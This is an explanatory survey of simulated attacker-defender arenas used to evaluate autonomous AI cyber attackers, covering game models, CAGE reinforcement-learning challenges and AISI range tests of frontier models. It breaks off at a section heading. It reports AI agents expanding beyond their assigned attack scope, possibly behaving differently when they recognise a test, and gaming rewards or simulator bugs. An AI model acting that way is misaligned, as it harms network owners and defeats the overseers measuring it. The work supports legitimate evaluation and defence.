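# Simulated attacker-defender arenas for studying autonomous cyber adversaries

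## What attack simulations are meant to reveal

An attacker-defender arena is an artificial setting in which researchers watch one party try to break into a computer network, often while another party tries to stop it. The arena may be a set of equations, a simplified simulation of a network, or a set of real machines disconnected from the internet. For a long time, both parties were people or scripts written by people. Researchers now also use artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which choose and carry out their own actions towards a set goal. They want to learn what an autonomous attacker would do, how far it would get and what would slow it down, preferably before one enters a real network.

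### Inside a cyber range

Much of the evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are isolated networks of real or virtual machines for practising or testing attack and defence. The machines, called hosts, include office computers, web servers and databases. Designers divide them into subnets. Hosts in the same subnet can reach one another easily, but there are barriers between subnets. Designers also create user accounts with different rights, from a clerk who can open a few folders to an administrator who controls everything, and they usually install software that records logins, running programs and network traffic. They then give the attacker a goal, which is often to capture a flag, a hidden piece of data that proves the attacker reached a given host. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on Dante, a training lab with 15 hosts, two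 subnets and 27 flags. The paper also used military-style exercises that had no flags, and for these it counted the hosts over which the attacker gained full control.

Suppose a range imitates a small company with a public website, an office subnet and a separate payroll subnet, and the attacker's goal is to copy one payroll file. The attacker starts outside the network and checks which machines respond and what software they run. The web server runs an old program with a known flaw, which lets the attacker issue commands on the server. This initial access is called the foothold. The server holds no payroll data and the attacker has only an account with few privileges on it, so the attacker searches the machine, finds a careless setting and uses it to gain administrator rights. A password left in a file also opens an office computer. Going from one compromised machine to others in the same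 network is called lateral movement. The attacker may have to do this several times, because each new machine gives a view of a different part of the network and may hold different passwords. Eventually the attacker finds the password of someone who works with payroll, logs in as that person, reads the file and sends a copy out.

Any of these steps can fail, and most leave traces in the logs. Real intrusions by AI agents also chain steps together. According to the FBI, the agents link several small misconfigurations until they reach administrator control (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Researchers build a whole network instead of setting a quiz because they need to test this chaining. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which language models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20–40% on adversarial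 tasks with many steps.

The attack in the payroll story took place in a static range, where automatic protections may run but no one responds to the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues complain that such an exercise "reduces to a puzzle with a fixed solution". In a dynamic range, a defender, human or AI, acts during the attack and may change the stolen password or cut the web server off from the office. The difference matters a lot for forecasting real attacks, because a clumsy attacker in a static range can set off every alarm without anyone responding. A success there is therefore best read as what the attacker could do to a network that nobody was watching.

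### From equations to live networks

People in the field often call all of these arenas simulations, but they differ greatly in realism. More realistic arenas cost more, run more slowly and make experiments harder to repeat.

The most abstract arena is a mathematical game, with players, permitted moves and payoffs. Suppose a defender can inspect one of two servers each night and an attacker breaks into one of them. The attacker gains 3 units from breaking into the valuable server and 1 from the other, but nothing if the defender inspects the server under attack. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. If the defender inspects the valuable server with probability *p*, the attacker expects to gain 3(1 − *p*) from attacking it and *p* from attacking the other. The defender does best by making these equal, which gives *p* = 3/4. By the same reasoning, the attacker should choose the valuable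 server only a quarter of the time, which most people would not guess. The answer is exact, easy to compute and reproducible, but the model leaves out software and passwords, and its payoffs are invented.

A simulation adds a network with simplified rules for what happens in it. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) describe the simulation used in the second CAGE challenge, a competition for AI defenders. It had thirteen computers and 158 possible defensive actions. Each computer was a black box in one of a few states ranging from clean to infected. They calculate that ten computers with ten programs each and ten settings per program would already offer a thousand actions. The simplification makes the simulation fast. When they timed the software, one step took about 3 milliseconds, so a researcher can run roughly a million steps in an hour and repeat the same episode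 as often as needed. However, an attacker in a simulation can exploit only the weaknesses that the programmers wrote into the rules.

An emulation runs real operating systems and software, usually on virtual machines. An attack succeeds only if it works on those systems, and it may work in a way the designers never thought of. Emulations also run in real time. On MHBench, an open-source emulation platform, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave each run 60 minutes. Their agents relied on large language models, whose output varies between runs, so a single run is a poor guide to the average, and each repetition takes another hour. An emulated company also lacks most of what a real one contains, such as staff who click on malicious links and servers that everybody has forgotten.

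An authorised test on a live network has all of that. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a team of AI agents that searched a university network of 8,000 hosts for weaknesses and outperformed nine of ten human participants. Dante, by comparison, has 15 machines. But a live test needs the owners' permission and someone to make sure that nothing breaks, and nobody can restore the whole network to its earlier state to repeat the test. It also still differs somewhat from a real attack, because an authorised tester avoids doing damage and has no reason to fear arrest.

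### Who the adversary is

The phrase "autonomous adversary" covers very different things. The most familiar is an AI agent that works for a human criminal or a state. The human wants money or secrets and picks the target, then leaves the technical work to the agent. Check Point Research, a security company's research arm, found exposed databases of one AI attack platform. IT-Online's summary, *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), reports that operators typically gave a goal and then did little more than check on progress. A lot depends on the scaffold, the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of action. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reached that view after disrupting an espionage campaign in November 2025. The attackers had used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do, but Anthropic gave the campaign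 its maximum risk score because an AI agent had orchestrated them.

An agent might also attack without being asked to. While doing an ordinary task, it might break into a system because that would help with the task, or because training gave it aims its developers did not intend. Experimenters cannot study this by ordering an attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list "scope expansion", action beyond the assigned task, among the behaviours that emerged in their ranges. But their attackers were told to attack from the start, so this is evidence about whether an agent respects the limits of an attack, and much weaker evidence about whether it would start one.

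Other agents follow a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next, learned by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, one program scores the agent's behaviour with a number, the reward, and another adjusts the policy so that high scores become more frequent. This may produce a strategy that no human would have written down, or one that nobody wanted. Lohn and colleagues point out that a defender rewarded only for keeping malicious software off every system could earn that reward by switching all the systems off. A policy trained only in a simulated network has learned only about that network. Unlike a language model, it has no general knowledge to draw on and cannot read a manual.

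### Can it, would it, and would it work elsewhere?

An agent's capability is what it can do when directed to. A range measures this fairly directly, since an agent that captures the flag has shown that it can. Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent that falls short may later succeed with the same model and a better scaffold. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues in which adversaries improved an agent's capability by more than 40% within a fixed computing budget.

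Propensity is an agent's tendency to attack without being told to. The number of flags an agent captures does not measure propensity. To measure it, an experimenter has to give the agent an opportunity to attack and observe what it does, and the result may be distorted if the agent recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Propensity matters little when a human directs the agent, because the human supplies the intent, but it is central when the concern is an agent that attacks unasked.

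The remaining question is external validity, or how far a test result holds outside the test. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, showed on a small scale how a result can fail to carry over. They wrote an imaginary ransomware intrusion of 11 events, five of them malicious, and rendered it in three formats used by monitoring tools. Two simple rule-following defenders spotted all five malicious events in every format. But one format records a program and its network connection in separate rows, and in that format one defender could trace only three of the five events to their source. Five events and two hand-written programs are too few to measure how common such failures are, and attackers may not fail in the same way as defenders. Still, Lohn and colleagues found the same brittleness in learned defenders, which struggled when the attacker changed tactics or the simulated network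 changed slightly. Claims that a skill will carry over to new conditions therefore seem to need evidence of their own.

### From training people to testing machines

Cyber ranges began as places to train people, and the glossary entry *cyber range* from NIST, the US standards agency, still describes a safe "sandbox" for hands-on training and exercises. Later tools automated part of the attacker's role. Caldera, from the US research organisation MITRE, can carry out a multi-step intrusion, but Barbieri and colleagues note that a human operator must first supply the addresses, passwords and file locations.

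The first big contest without human players ended in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started with more than 100 teams, and seven reached the final. According to DARPA's programme page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, each team's system had to find flaws in software that nobody had analysed before. It earned points for protecting its hosts, finding weaknesses across the network and keeping the software working. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported a budget of $55 million and a game of 96 rounds. The machines stood on a stage with no outside network link, and a robot transferred the data on Blu-ray discs. A system called Mayhem won the $2 million first prize.

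Mayhem then entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the same city, against some of the best human teams in the world. In the announcement that DARPA (2016) published, the programme manager, Mike Walker, said that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." Mayhem came last of 15. It scored 72,047 points, according to a talk at ISSISP, a security summer school held in 2017, less than 2% behind the team above it and well short of the winners' 113,555. The episode is an early lesson in external validity, since first place among machines was a poor guide to how a machine would do against people. Walker predicted the result correctly, but he knew both contests well and did not rely on the score of either.

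The finalists used almost no machine learning. According to Lohn and colleagues, they relied on techniques that people had mostly specified in advance, even though a reinforcement-learning system had beaten a world champion at the board game Go that same year. As late as 2020, they write, one of the most advanced machine-learning tools for cybersecurity available online was an undergraduate's thesis project. Between 2021 and 2023, defence researchers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, along with Microsoft, released or described at least six simulated networks for training agents. The report that lists these networks found no autonomous defence system in operational use.

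Language models sped up progress because they had broad knowledge of software and could type commands into real machines, so researchers no longer had to reduce a network to a short list of moves. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that AI agents went from solving 6% of standard capture-the-flag puzzles to over 75% within twenty months. Once nearly every new model could solve them, the puzzles no longer distinguished strong attackers from very strong ones, so researchers moved on to cyber ranges.

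By late 2026 criminals had AI attack agents too. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure since at least October. The same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The best known of these tools is ARTEX. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) covers an earlier FBI alert, which said attackers had used ARTEX since August. WOKV's *What is ARTEX* quotes Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, who saw no new classes of attack, only what human hackers already do, done faster and against more targets.

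Researchers still need to forecast how much stronger AI hacking agents will get, whether they will learn to evade detection, and whether some will attack without being told to. They no longer need an arena to find out whether criminals will let AI agents do their hacking.

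## Game models and learning agents in simplified networks

One way to forecast an attacker's behaviour is to assume that the attacker is rational and work out which attack would benefit them most. A modeller lists the players and their possible actions, assigns a cost to each action, and decides how much each player can see of what the other is doing. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could gain by changing only their own, like the one in the game of the two servers.

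### Markov games

An intrusion takes many moves, and each move changes what is possible next. The standard model for this is the Markov game. With two players it has these parts:

- a set of states, *S*, which might record for every host whether the attacker has found it, has a foothold on it or controls it fully;
- a set of actions for the defender, *X*, and another for the attacker, *Y*;
- a transition rule, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *x*, *y*), which is the probability that state *s* turns into state *s*′ when the defender plays *x* and the attacker plays *y*;
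- a reward for each player at every step, *u*(*s*, *x*, *y*) for the defender and *v*(*s*, *x*, *y*) for the attacker;
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In a Markov game, the next state depends only on the current state and the two players' actions. Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) built a simulator on this model in *Towards a Multi-Agent Simulation of Cyber-attackers and Cyber-defenders Battles*. It represents each host as a set of properties, and an agent's action changes some of them.

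If the defender follows policy π and the attacker follows policy σ, the defender can expect a total of

*U*(π, σ) = E[ Σ γᵗ *u*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) ],

where E is the average over chance events and the sum runs over all steps *t*. The attacker's total, *V*(π, σ), has *v* in place of *u*. The pair (π₀, σ₀) is a Nash equilibrium when

*U*(π₀, σ₀) ≥ *U*(π, σ₀) for every π, and *V*(π₀, σ₀) ≥ *V*(π₀, σ) for every σ.

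In a real network neither side sees the whole state. The defender has alerts and logs, and the attacker knows only the hosts it has found. The full model therefore gives each player its own observations to act on.

The solution means that an attacker who has exactly these actions, rewards and observations, and who reasons without error, cannot do better than σ₀ against a defender who plays π₀. Real attackers may be careless or misinformed, or may want something the modeller left out of the rewards. A game can also have several equilibria, with no indication of which one people would settle on.

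### FlipIt: how often an attacker should strike

FlipIt is a much simpler game about stealth, and its periodic version has an exact solution. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) had in mind attackers who steal everything on a system, including its secret keys, without the owner noticing. Two players compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can move at any time to take control of it, but each move has a cost. The defender's move might be reinstalling the server or resetting the password. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's benefit is the fraction of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

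Suppose both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point, the defender *d* times a day and the attacker *a* times, with *a* smaller than *d*. At most one attack can fall between two defensive moves, and the probability that one does is *a*/*d*. The attack is equally likely to come at any point in that interval, so on average the attacker holds the resource for half of the interval. The attacker's share of the time is therefore *a*/(2*d*). If the attacker is the faster player, the roles swap and the attacker's share is 1 − *d*/(2*a*).

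The costs determine the speeds *a* and *d*. A defensive move costs *c* and an attack costs *k*, both measured in days of control. A slower attacker's benefit is *a*/(2*d*) − *ka*, or *a* × (1/(2*d*) − *k*). The attacker should speed up if the bracket is positive and quit if it is negative, so a slower attacker stays in the game only if it is zero, which gives *d* = 1/(2*k*). The defender's benefit is 1 − *a*/(2*d*) − *cd*, which is highest when *a* = 2*cd*². With *c* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the defender moves every two days, the attacker moves every four, and the attacker holds the resource 25% of the time. This agrees with van Dijk and colleagues' theorem, and their formulas for equal costs and for attacks that cost less than defensive moves give the other two rows.

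| Attacker's cost per move | Attacker's moves per day | Defender's moves per day | Attacker's share of the time | Attacker's benefit | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 | 0 |

In the defender's column, the defender moves twice as often when the attacker's cost first halves. When the cost halves again, the defender returns to moving every two days, because each clean-up now gains so little time that the extra effort isn't worthwhile.

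These numbers depend heavily on what the players know. Suppose the defender commits to a pace in advance and the attacker can see it. Against an attacker whose moves cost 1, a pace slightly faster than once every two days makes every attack cost more than it gains, so the attacker drops out. The attacker's share falls from 25% to zero, and the defender's benefit rises from 0.5 to almost 0.75. Against an attacker whose moves cost 0.25, the defender would have to move more than twice a day, which costs more than the resource is worth.

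If the attacker learns, on every move, when the defender last moved, it can exploit a regular defence schedule by striking just after each clean-up and holding the resource most of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender should randomise the gaps between its moves so that the time since the last one does not help predict the next. The attacker's best reply is then to strike at regular intervals, without using the extra information.

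FlipIt also assumes that every move succeeds and that the players compete for a single resource. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended it to several resources because real systems have many. The figures of 25, 50 and 75% can't safely be applied to real systems, but it seems safe to apply the conclusion that cheaper attacks favour the attacker, which matters if AI agents make intrusions cheap.

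### When the payoffs come from a simulator

In all but very small networks, the payoffs can't be written down directly, so they have to be estimated by running each pair of strategies against each other many times. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes the usual method. It starts with a few attacker and defender policies, simulates every pairing, and solves the resulting payoff table for each side's equilibrium mixture of policies. It then trains a new attacker against the defenders' mixture and a new defender against the attackers' mixture, adds both to the table, and repeats until neither new policy improves its side's payoff. With 20 policies on each side, there are 400 pairings to simulate. Lanier and colleagues reduce the number of simulations by running only the pairings that could change the equilibrium and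 predicting the payoffs of the rest.

A solution's exploitability is the most that either player could still gain by switching strategy, and it is zero at a perfect equilibrium. Measuring it requires searching for a better strategy, and that search can fail. In *AI vs. AI*, a 2024 poster on British defence research, Miles reports that BAE Systems used a similar training loop in the second CAGE challenge and cut its defender's exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50, which he describes as "red unable to win". The attacker's best reply cannot do worse than its present strategy, because the attacker could always keep that strategy. The negative number therefore means that the training did not find the best attack. The result is decent evidence that one training method could not beat this defender, but much weaker evidence that no attacker could.

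### One step in CAGE

Most reinforcement-learning arenas simplify the game further by letting only one side learn. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the defender learns and the attacker is part of the environment, along with the hosts and ordinary users. CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, works this way. In Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, the attacker was originally the learner. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as an arena for network attack without an active defence, although other researchers have since trained both sides in it.

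The second CAGE challenge uses a small network with three subnets, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). The user subnet has five machines, the enterprise subnet has three hosts and the defender's own machine, and the operational subnet has four hosts, including the attacker's target. Firewalls force the attacker to go through the enterprise subnet to reach the target.

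When the attacker breaks into a user machine, the defender can't see the break-in directly and has to infer it from 52 bits, four for each host. The defender then picks a host and can analyse it, remove malicious software, restore it to a clean condition or set up a decoy. According to *Ask the Expert* (2026), the first CAGE challenge offered 54 choices, made up of four actions on each of 13 hosts and two that concern the whole network. The simulator then updates the network and gives the defender a reward, which is never positive. As *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) explains, the defender loses points every turn for each host on which the attacker has privileged access, and more for valuable hosts. It also loses points for restoring a host, so it has to decide whether its suspicion is strong enough to justify the penalty.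 In the experiments in *Ask the Expert*, an episode lasts 100 steps.

The challenge's attackers follow scripts. One, called B-line, starts with information about part of the network and takes the shortest path to the target. Another, called Meander, starts with no information and searches each subnet for a host that leads to the next. A defender can earn an excellent score by learning the patterns in these two scripts.

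The fourth CAGE challenge is bigger, with five defenders, up to six attackers, a changing number of hosts, and simulated staff. The defenders lose points whenever the staff cannot work. But the standard attacker still chooses its actions from a table of probabilities. For example, once it has user-level access to a host, it may look for more hosts or try to become administrator, with a 50% chance of each.

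### Attackers that learn a defender's blind spots

A defender trained against a scripted attacker may have weaknesses that the script never tests. Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, looked for them by freezing a trained CybORG defender and training an attacker against it. The attacker could not read the defender's internal settings and could influence what the defender saw only by acting in the network. The defender had done well against the scripted attackers, but its ability to protect the target server fell by over 40% against the trained one.

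*The MAL Simulator* (2026) reported a similar result in a simulator that represents possible attacks as a graph. Every defender did significantly worse against a learned attacker that it had not encountered before. The scripted attackers had chosen roughly equally between the available paths. The learned attacker more often took a path through software flaws, which may explain the drop because that path was quicker and had fewer steps that a defender could observe.

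Masukawa and colleagues report the largest effects. In their system, Trident, one language model summarises the logs of earlier fights, a second proposes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into a program that runs against a frozen defender. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the second model, which has 7 billion parameters, rewarding it for milestones such as gaining administrator rights. In the fourth CAGE challenge, these attackers raised the losses of four defenders by an average of 628%. An attacker trained by a conventional method raised them by only 36%, and one defender did better against it than against the standard scripted attacker. In another simulator, CyberWheel, both kinds of learned attacker cut the defender's reward by about 99% or more, and the conventional one did slightly better.

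Much of the damage done by Trident's trained attacker came from replacing a weak attacker with a more aggressive one, though training probably added something. A few months later, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, wrote a tougher attacker by hand, without learning or a language model. They kept the standard attacker's actions, changed some probabilities so that it escalated faster and did more damage, and made it return to hosts it already controlled. H-MARL Expert, one of the two reference defenders in the field, scored −842.76 against it, compared with −136.43 against the standard attacker and −849.85 against Trident's. A graph-based defender took nearly twice as much damage from Trident's attacker as from the hand-written one, but the two teams may have run different copies of that defender.

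### Training both sides together

An attacker trained against a frozen defender has an unrealistic advantage, since real defenders change. In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) let both sides adapt in the fourth CAGE challenge. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps high-scoring strategies, mixes and mutates them, and tests the offspring. Each side had a population of ten strategies, and when both sides evolved, every attacker strategy played against every defender strategy.

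When only one side evolved, its performance reached higher peaks and held them longer. When both sides evolved, the highs and lows shrank and performance fluctuated. This would be expected if a learned attacker succeeds partly by memorising its opponent, so its score against a frozen defender probably overstates how well it would do against one that adapts. The experiments were too small to establish how a long contest would turn out, with 75 steps per episode compared with the 500 used by both Trident and Rice and colleagues.

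Opponents that adapt also make learning harder. *SoK* (2026), a survey of pitfalls in applying reinforcement learning to security, notes that the usual mathematics assumes the environment changes according to fixed rules, which an adapting adversary violates. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues recommended finding out whether good defenders need to train against attacker agents at all, partly because such agents might spread. Results since then suggest that defenders need stronger attackers at least for testing.

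### Do learned attackers show what is coming?

Some researchers hope that training attackers and defenders against each other will reveal new strategies as well as improve tests. Miles writes that it could identify the next generation of attack tactics, including ones that target the AI defender itself. Hicks and colleagues say more cautiously that it might in principle produce new strategies early enough for defenders of real networks to prepare.

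Learned attackers have found some sensible tactics that the standard scripts lacked. The attacker in *The MAL Simulator* came to prefer the less visible path without being told to. In CyberWheel, Trident wrote a rule for abandoning a host after repeated failures, in case the host was a decoy. However, any experienced human intruder would recognise these tactics, and the attackers built them from moves that the designers had supplied.

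The designers of these arenas severely limit what an attacker can do. An attacker in the fourth CAGE challenge has eight actions, including scanning, exploiting a service, escalating its privileges and looking for decoys. It cannot bribe an employee, and it cannot write a more convincing phishing email because phishing happens automatically, with a small fixed probability. Sometimes the designers choose the strategy too. In work with the telecoms company BT that Miles describes, human security experts helped define strategies such as the fastest or stealthiest route to a target, and the researchers wrote these into the reward. The trained attackers found and captured their targets in networks of ten machines.

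Learning agents also learn to exploit whatever earns points, including mistakes in the simulator. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent which learns from such artefacts may do very well in simulation but behave badly and unpredictably outside it. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* used a rewritten version of the second CAGE challenge that removes bugs. In the fourth challenge, Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards an order to a defender that is still busy with its last action. If the order was to restore a host, the team loses a point anyway. The two reference defenders check whether they are busy before acting. When the researchers switched that check off, one of the defenders, KEEP, lost an additional 99.58 points per episode, about half its usual loss. Almost all of the additional loss came from penalties for restorations that never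 took place.

Even with the check on, restoration charges made up 41.4% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker, so a fall in a defender's score doesn't measure harm to the network alone. The same is true in CyberWheel, where the defender's reward reflects its success with decoys. An attacker that avoids decoys can sharply lower the defender's score without doing proportionally more damage. Small differences in score may not reflect a real difference between defenders. Rice and colleagues found that two runs of an identical defender could differ by up to 14.9 points, while 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard.

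An attacker can also write its own commands instead of choosing from a fixed menu of actions. In 2026 two students at Stanford University trained an open language model with 9 billion parameters to issue real shell commands, the text instructions that administrators use to control a computer. The attacker and a defender trained against each other on an isolated network of four machines. A separate learned policy picked a machine and a tool, and the language model wrote the command. The attacker stole login details in 5% of episodes before training and 71% after, and captured a user-level flag in 2% before and 21% after. The trained attacker also once captured a flag that required administrator rights.

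The students ran each set-up only once and had planted many overlapping weaknesses. They also had to keep fixing the rewards. When valid commands earned a small bonus, the attacker repeatedly ran harmless scans. It also stopped after stealing passwords when those earned a bonus. Using real commands widens the range of attacks an attacker could invent, but it can still learn to exploit the scoring.

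### From simulation to real machines

The remaining test is whether an agent trained in a simplified network still works on real software. Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists, divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated network and a real one, including its users and attackers. The second is how designers turn a network into a learning problem. For example, a simulator may show the defender outright that a host is compromised, which no monitoring tool can do reliably. It may also make the attacker and defender take turns, whereas in a real network both act at once and restoring a host can take many minutes.

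There is little published evidence of successful transfer. A poster by Miles describes a matched simulator and emulator called CAESAR, in which the agents' actions and observations follow those of real attack and defence tools. Training in the simulator and then transferring the agents was more than 1,000 times as fast as training on a real system, and in 2024 the team announced its first successful transfer from simulation into emulation. The poster gives no figures for how the agents performed after transfer. Hicks and colleagues cite a second British effort, which moved a defender from a simulator called PrimAITE to a system of virtual machines and hardware with some success, but only after a lot of engineering.

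Designers mostly accept these criticisms and have practical answers. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking a simulation against real software, building observations from existing monitoring tools, varying the attackers, and reporting what happened to the hosts as well as the score. Training on varied networks also seems to help. Researchers on the project behind CAESAR had a language model generate 80 network layouts, and defenders that trained on more of them did better on layouts they had never seen. Masukawa and colleagues designed Trident so that others can plug in more realistic environments, although they acknowledge that each new one would need its own hand-written prompts, log readers and rewards.

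As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Real intruders have therefore probably never faced the kind of defender whose blind spots Trident and Meijer's attacker exploited.

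## AI attackers in ranges where nobody fights back

A language model in a cyber range can write a new program when it lacks the tool it needs, so it is not limited to a fixed set of moves. Some of the best evidence on how far this gets an attacker comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its main results come from three static ranges called The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

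AISI used to adapt capture-the-flag puzzles that others had published. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring in a real network. AISI therefore began to commission its own networks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The agent starts with access to the network, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded, and then works alone. A 32-step route leads from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The designers planted the weaknesses along this route, so they know every step and can score an attempt by the number of steps completed. SpecterOps, a security company, designed and built both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes AISI's thanks for the work.

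Cooling Tower has seven steps. Its target is an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery, but an agent also has to get through ordinary IT systems.

Both ranges favour the attacker. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the ranges lack protective software that real companies often use, and an agent is not penalised for setting off alarms.

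The main limit on an attempt is the token budget, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. AISI gave the strongest models ten attempts each at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Several older models had 15 attempts with 10 million tokens but only five with 100 million, and the oldest never got more than 10 million. Some averages for large budgets therefore come from very few attempts.

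### What a larger budget buys

In March 2026 AISI published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released over eighteen months. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8.

The same models also got further when AISI let them use more tokens. Progress was log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of steps:

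steps ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens),

where *b* is the number of steps that a tenfold increase adds and *a* sets the starting level. The study found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement, only a willingness to pay for more tokens.

Opus 4.6's average rose from 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens to about 16 with 100 million, so *b* is about 6, or a little under two steps for every doubling of the budget. If that trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need a billion tokens to average 22 steps. In April, Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, a tenth of that budget.

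Larger token budgets help the newest models more than older ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduces an AISI chart in which GPT-4o's progress levels off early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply beyond 1 million tokens. Weak agents probably level off because, once stuck, they use the rest of their budget repeating things that have already failed. The "no plateau" finding therefore applies mostly to recent models, and tests with small budgets will understate the newest models' abilities most.

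Step counts can also exaggerate progress. The best single attempt in the March study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole route, or 43%. The ten remaining steps would take the expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed ones.

A month later AISI raised its estimate of the human time for the full 32-step route from 14 hours to 20, without explaining the change. The lower estimate is for "a human expert" and the higher one for "humans", so AISI may have had different people in mind, but that is a guess. The sensible reading is 14 to 20 hours. The difference matters only for comparisons between AI and human speed, which are rough anyway.

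### From partial attacks to complete ones

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts in AISI's April report. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. An agent can be good at every stage of an attack and still usually fail to finish it, so the 30% completion rate is consistent with the 73% success rate on puzzles.

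If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of completing them all is *p*³². A 30% chance of completing the range requires a *p* of about 96.3%, and a 60% chance requires about 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an agent that fails at one can try again, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they help explain why complete attacks can appear suddenly after a long period with none, and why a small gain in reliability can double their number.

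In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead of the older one by chance nearly one time in five.

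Cooling Tower gives better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview had improved. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The most recent models in the March study had averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no attempt had got beyond three. AISI warned against concluding from the earlier version's failure to complete the range that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. When a range has a single planted route, an agent that gets stuck on one step has no chance to show whether it could do the later ones.

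*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents a set of open ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found similarly uneven performance. Leading AI systems could exploit real weaknesses in websites and move through company-like internal networks, but they missed hidden openings, struggled with long sequences of actions after the first break-in, and did much better on some runs than on others.

Because of that variation, experimenters need to run repeated attempts, each on a clean network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made against a target. If experimenters don't restore a range properly between attempts, they may credit an agent with work it didn't do.

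### Planted and unplanted routes

When designers plant an attack route in a range, they know the range can be solved, so they can count the steps, estimate how long a person would need, and attribute a failure to the agent. But planting the route also limits what they can conclude from a success. The designers chose the weaknesses, usually from kinds that experts already know, and linked them so that each leads to the next. An agent can succeed by recognising familiar problems and working through them in order. It may even assume, correctly, that a route exists and that persistence will help.

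A real intruder has no guarantee that a route to the target exists. To test an attacker under the same condition, designers can build a network as securely as they reasonably can and leave the attacker to look for something they missed. A success then shows that the attacker found a route the designers didn't know about. It also exposes mistakes in the network that may exist elsewhere.

The drawback of an unplanted range is that a failure is hard to interpret, because the attacker may have been too weak or the network may have had no route to find. Designers also have no list of steps for awarding partial credit, and they can't estimate how long a human would take on a route they have never seen. The range becomes much more informative once somebody solves it, because designers then know that a route exists and can treat earlier failures as evidence about the agents that failed.

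### Zero Energy

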